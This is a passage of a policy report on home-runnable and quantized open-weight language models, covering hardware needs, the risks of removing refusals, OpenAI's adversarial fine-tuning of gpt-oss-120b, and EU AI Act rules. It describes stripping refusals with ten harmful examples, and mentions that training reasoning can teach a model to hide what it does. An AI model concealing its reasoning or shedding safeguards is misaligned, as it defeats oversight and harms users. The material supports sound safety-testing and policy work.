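Alibaba also has a 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship called Qwen4-Max, but the shared name alone doesn't make the small model a variant of it. Most of the files that fit on a home computer aren't official either. oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) lists 16-bit, FP8 and GGUF versions, but its command for the GGUF version downloads the file from the llama.cpp developers' account. Even without the lookup table, an FP8 version would take at least 35 GB, too much for a 24 GB card.

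Tencent released the weights of Hy4 flash on 18 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026), and its own quantized GGUF files a week later. It published the GGUF files under the name of AngelSlim, its compression project, so readers have to know that connection to recognize them as official.

| Version of Hy4 flash | File size |
|---|---|
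| Original | 410 GiB |
| Q4_K_M | 157 GiB |
| Q3_K | 145 GiB |
| IQ2-AH | 126 GiB |

The smallest file averages about 4.8 bits per parameter, despite the "2" in its name. All three quantized files are large for their labels, probably because Hy4 flash's lookup table is stored more precisely than the rest of the model. In Tencent's tests, which covered software engineering, automation and making presentations but not refusals, the Q3_K version stayed within 0.4 points of the original on all four scores.

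TechNode's *Tencent brings Hy4 flash to desktop computers with quantized model release* (2026) reports that Q3_K generates 47 to 50 tokens per second on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. On a 64 GB Mac mini, a program called Strata reaches about 17 tokens per second by loading experts from the SSD as the model needs them. This is possible because the model has only 12 billion active parameters, according to RigBase's *Best home rig for Hy4 Flash*. With 4-bit weights and an SSD that delivers 6 GB per second, reading those parameters would take one second for each token, whereas a conventional model of the same size would have to read all 224 billion, which would take 19 seconds. To reach 17 tokens per second, the Mac mini must already have most of the required experts in memory. Tencent also uses a small draft model that proposes several tokens at a time for the large model to check.

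According to Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026), the company Axel Labs ran the 748-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a single RTX 4090, using DeepSeek's official FP8 and MXFP4 files without further quantization. The model generated 79 tokens per second in one long programming task and averaged 43 in 18 shorter ones. With a 128,000-token document, the first word took more than three minutes to appear, but the model found all three values hidden in the text.

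The graphics card held less than 5 percent of the data. The rest took up 468 GiB of ordinary memory in a server, so this was not a home computer in the usual sense. Axel Labs has not published its software or the cost of the machine. The official low-precision files take up 510 GB, while the same parameters would take up about 1,500 GB at 16 bits. Epoch AI had expected that moving weights out of graphics memory would narrow the lag only modestly, because it usually makes models much slower. Judging by these speeds, the slowdown seems to have become smaller, at least for mixture-of-experts models.

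Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes community conversions for smaller machines. With the lookup table on an SSD, the smallest needs 122 GB of memory, which barely fits in a 128 GB computer. The next size up matches the original's most likely next token 88 percent of the time but needs 140 GB.

### Benefits of wider access

Privacy is the clearest benefit for a hospital or law firm, because its documents never have to leave the building. Staff can even carry a GGUF file on a USB drive to computers without internet access, as He and colleagues point out. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯混元Hy4 flash开源量化权重* (2026) makes a similar case for office work. But a model that gets 45 percent of medical exam questions wrong is of limited use to a doctor, and a large hospital could keep its data just as private by running the full R1 on its own server. Hy4 flash may be a better compromise on machines that can hold it,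 though no one has repeated the medical test with it.

A local model saves money mainly for people who already own the hardware. If an online service charges $1 per million tokens, the $2,500 for a graphics card would buy 2.5 billion tokens. A card generating 50 tokens per second would have to run nonstop for 19 months to produce as many, and the electricity would cost extra. Data centres are cheaper partly because they serve many users at once. With Qwen4-35B-A3B, one data-centre GPU produces about 330 tokens per second for a single request but a total of 2,660 for 64 simultaneous requests, according to oaoage.

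Research has benefited more clearly. Yamaguchi and colleagues used the R1 students to study how reasoning leads to a refusal, and Wang and colleagues retrained them to refuse more often. Running either experiment on the full R1 would have been impractical for most university groups. But results from small models may not hold for large ones, and the R1 students behave differently from their teacher.

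Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* argues that models for personal computers are accessible to billions of people. That is true of the smallest models, but a graphics card with 24 or 32 GB of memory is still expensive for most households.

### Risks of wider access

When a model runs on someone's own computer, no company can monitor its use, block the user or withdraw the file after discovering a problem. This removes substantial protection. On DeepSeek's own service, a filter stops most of R1's unsafe replies to jailbreaks, but people who download the weights don't get that filter. These limits apply to every open-weight model, though, and a determined attacker can rent a server and run the stronger parent model. Variants add the most risk among people who wouldn't bother to rent a server, or who want to avoid leaving records with a rental company.

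Removing the remaining refusals takes little effort. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, ten harmful examples were enough to make a 4-bit Llama 2 7B, which is small enough to fit on a gaming card, comply with most harmful requests. But the model's limited knowledge limits the harm it can do. A model that does poorly on medical exams is probably an unreliable guide to making a dangerous substance. This protection weakens as small models improve.

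Programming may be a more immediate concern, because it depends less on memorized facts and small models have become good at it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security patches that had not yet reached users to work out the attacks. The test doesn't show that a model on a home computer could do the same, but if Epoch AI's estimated lag of 6 to 12 months still holds, a gaming card could run a model with similar abilities within about a year of their first appearance in a frontier model. Software companies can use that time to fix vulnerabilities and deliver patches faster, which would help even against open-weight models that nobody can withdraw.

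## 2024 to 2026: what developers test and what rules require for variants

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it published safety results for the same 4-bit files that people download. Meta, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published much less about the safety of their variants. European rules don't require them to publish more. The European Commission treats a developer's own quantized file as the same model as the original, and most changes that outsiders make are too small to create new duties.

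### What each developer reports

| Variants | Safety information from the developer | Safety test of the released file |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized Llama 3.2, 2024 | Same requirements as the originals, no scores | Not stated |
| R1 students, January 2025 | Scores for R1 and V3 | No results for the students |
| Qwen quantized and distilled models, 2023 to 2025 | Comparisons of skills | Not stated |
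| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Results for both sizes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 20 benchmarks, none of refusals | Not stated |
| Gemma 4 QAT, June 2026 | Announcement covers quality and memory | Not stated |

"Not stated" doesn't mean that the developer ran no tests, only that users can't tell.

Meta argued that it was better placed than volunteers to quantize Llama, partly because it had access to full safety evaluations. But its claim that the quantized models meet the same safety requirements could mean either that each model passed the same tests or only that Meta applied the same policy. Even a model that passed could refuse less often than the original. The claim also covers models made with two very different methods, QLoRA and SpinQuant.

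Google promises that its QAT files preserve Gemma 4's "capabilities and quality" but doesn't mention refusals. DeepSeek tested the teacher model but left testing of the distilled student models to outsiders. Alibaba compared its early 4-bit files with the original models on knowledge and programming, so adding a refusal test would have taken little extra work.

Moonshot AI tested the exact INT4 version of Kimi K2 Thinking that it released, but only for skills. The 20 benchmarks it lists include one on health conversations but none that measures how often the model declines harmful requests. NVIDIA, which hosts a copy of the model card, tells developers using the model to check that it meets their industry's requirements and to address unforeseen misuse.

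### How the gpt-oss files behave by default

OpenAI sent both gpt-oss models requests for content its policies forbid and had other models judge whether the replies were unsafe. On the standard set, both generally scored within one or two points of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed reasoning models. They tended to do better than o4-mini on a harder set of longer conversations, and they resisted known jailbreaks about as well as it did.

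The smaller model did worse than o4-mini on one category of the harder set, requests about illicit or violent activities. OpenAI reports no such weakness in the larger model, so testing only the larger model would not have revealed it.

Both models were also worse than o4-mini at obeying a system message (instructions from whoever runs the model) when a user's message contradicted it, so safety instructions that a company adds are less reliable. OpenAI chose not to train the models' visible reasoning to follow its safety policies, because such training can teach a model to hide what it is doing. It advises developers to filter the reasoning before showing it to users.

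### Training gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous

Refusal tests show how an unmodified model behaves. Because OpenAI can't withdraw published weights, it also tested how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become if someone removed its safeguards. It simulated an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a large computing budget.

For the attack, OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which it says can be highly effective. It then used reinforcement learning to train separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. It trained the biology version to browse the web and gave it training material from human experts, and it trained the cybersecurity version on hacking puzzles.

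OpenAI compared the models with scientists on several biology tests:

| Test | Human scores | Models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Solving virology laboratory problems | Average 40% | Above |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Below both |
| Knowledge that scientists gain from experience | 80th percentile 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 80th percentile 36.4% | Below |

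The specially trained version scored three percentage points below OpenAI's o3 on professional-level cybersecurity puzzles. No model broke into any of five simulated networks, even with hints.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that in neither area did the model reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI also found that existing open models, including Kimi K2 and a reasoning version of Qwen3, came close to the retrained gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. Those models had neither web access nor special training, so the comparison probably understated what they could do, which strengthens OpenAI's argument that its release added little danger.

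METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang examined the method as outside reviewers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they marked as most urgent. The result still depends on thresholds that OpenAI set itself and on the tools available in August 2025. OpenAI acknowledges that better tools could raise the cybersecurity scores.

### What this implies for the 20B model

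OpenAI did not repeat the attack on gpt-oss-20b. The smaller model is a sibling of the 120B one, with its own training run, and it generally scores lower:

| Test, at the highest reasoning setting where it applies | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA Diamond, no tools) | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 57.6% | 42.5% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 16.8% | 6.7% |
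| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 62.4% | 60.7% |

If OpenAI's attack could not raise the 120B model to the High level, it would probably fail with the 20B model too. This inference is strongest for biology, where the 20B model's weaker factual knowledge should hold it back. The two models are nearly equal in programming, so the 120B result provides less of a safety margin there.

However, the smaller model is easier to attack. It has less than a fifth of the parameters, so retraining it takes much less memory. An attacker could probably do less harm with it, but more people could afford to retrain it.

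The same reasoning applies to quantized variants. Quantization rarely makes a model more capable, so a test of the worst an attacker could do with the parent also covers its 4-bit version reasonably well. The parent's refusal rate doesn't carry over as well, because quantization can lower it while leaving capabilities intact.

### When a variant counts as a new model in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning the organizations that develop them and offer them on the European market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets those duties. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

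The amount of computation used in training largely determines which rules apply. The Commission generally counts a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the provider must then assess and reduce severe risks. For many models, a simple formula gives an estimate:

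training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For R1, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, this comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 2.1 million GPU hours OpenAI reports for gpt-oss-120b correspond to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if the chips ran at half their peak speed. Both estimates are well below the systemic-risk threshold, but they leave out some computation the Commission would count, such as generating private training data. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so training it on about 16 trillion tokens would cross the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

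A developer's own quantized file doesn't count as a new model. The Commission considers that a model's life starts with its large pre-training run and includes everything the provider does to it afterwards. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's analysis, says this later work is "never a new model". Google's existing duties for Gemma therefore also cover its QAT files.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. That deadline applies throughout a model's life, so a new official 4-bit file of Gemma 3 would presumably get it too.

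The Commission would probably consider Alibaba's distilled Qwen3 models separate models because each had its own pre-training run, even though they share teachers.

### The one-third rule for outsiders

A person or company that changes another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

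DeepSeek's 32B student is a useful test case, because DeepSeek built it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The distillation set had 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek went through it up to three times:

6 × 32 billion × 12.9 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, which gives 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 32B model. The threshold is a third of that, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek's distillation used roughly one 460th of that threshold. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek's distillation would be far below that as well.

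The Commission doesn't count the computation used to train the teacher. If it did, R1's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would put the student over the limit.

Compute is therefore a poor measure of how much distillation changes a model. DeepSeek's student was much better at science questions than an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size, and it answered in a new way. The Commission could still decide that such a change is significant, since the one-third rule is only indicative. But if the Commission follows the rule, DeepSeek has no duties as provider of the student, and Alibaba isn't responsible for what DeepSeek changed.

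Community conversions fall even further below the threshold because ordinary post-training quantization involves little or no training. Fine-tuning a model on ten harmful examples to remove its refusals also falls well below the threshold.

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to impose fines, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The EU had amended the AI Act shortly before, but the law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the amendments, *EU AI Act News* (2026), mentions no change to how the Act treats modified models.

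### Relying on the parent's risk assessment

Providers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. PPC Land reported in 2025 that Meta would not sign the code. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out two routes that matter for variants.

When an existing model changes, for example through official quantization, the company must update its risk report if it has reason to believe that the change has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. Further post-training could have this effect. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. It doesn't have to repeat parts of the old assessment that still apply.

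The second route lets a company compare a separate model with a "safe reference model" that has already gone through the process or was on the market before the code. The new model counts as similarly safe if it meets three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the risk in question.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant short benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
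3. The company knows of no difference, including in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to expect such an increase.

A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluation. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, uses Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku as an example. A company that releases all three together could demonstrate the safety of the largest and apply similar safeguards to the others.

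The benchmark condition suits risks that grow with capability, but a smaller or compressed model can meet it by being slightly worse at everything. The third condition covers weaker refusals, but a company that never measured refusals might not know of any difference. However, Samwald and colleagues require a wide safety margin for uncertainty, and published studies of quantized models arguably make weaker refusals foreseeable. A cautious company would therefore test refusals before relying on these conditions.

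### Licences come from the starting model

A distilled model's licence depends mainly on whose weights it contains. R1 has the permissive MIT licence, but its four distilled Qwen variants derive from models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, modification and redistribution as long as people keep the required notices.

Meta's community licences also apply to the two Llama student models. These licences prohibit certain uses and require a "Built with Llama" notice. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask for separate permission. Neither Apache 2.0 nor Meta's licences require anyone to check whether a modified model still refuses harmful requests.

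EU law doesn't require providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk to keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators. But the Commission doesn't regard a licence with a user limit as free and open-source, so Llama's 700-million-user limit rules out this exemption. Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B for 370,000 GPU hours, or about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP by the Commission's method, so the model is probably general-purpose and Meta would have to document its testing by August 2027. The provider of a comparable model under Apache 2.0 would be exempt. Both providers would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

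### Whether developers should test every variant

One argument against testing every file is the time it would take. Google's Gemma 4 QAT release alone had 16 combinations of model and format. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of a systemic risk. Running one 20-day evaluation per file, one after another, would take 320 business days, and most of the results would probably repeat what Google had learned from the parent models.

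A refusal test takes far fewer resources than a dangerous-capability test. Kadadekar needed about 40 minutes of GPU time per file for models with up to 7 billion parameters. At that rate, 16 files would take about 11 hours, though Google's larger models would need more. Reading a sample of the replies would add some staff time. The resources required are therefore a good reason not to repeat every dangerous-capability test, but a weak reason to skip refusal tests.

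Another objection is that refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model, since an attacker can train them away or download a version without them. OpenAI began its own attack by training them away. Against a determined attacker, the limits of the model's abilities matter more than its refusal rate, and developers can often estimate those limits from the parent model.

But many people never modify the file. They install it through an app and may not know that it differs from the model whose safety results they have read. For a teenager or someone in a crisis, the default behaviour is the only safeguard the model provides. Samwald and colleagues list both the number of users and the ease of removing a model's guardrails as possible sources of systemic risk. A 4-bit file for phones may reach far more people than its parent model, which is a reason to test it even if attackers can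 get around its refusals.

Testing official files would not cover the many community conversions, which developers can't control, but it would give the people who make those conversions a reference. If Google published refusal rates for a Gemma model and its official 4-bit file, along with the prompts and the judge model, Unsloth could run the same test on its own conversion and see whether its refusal rate had dropped.
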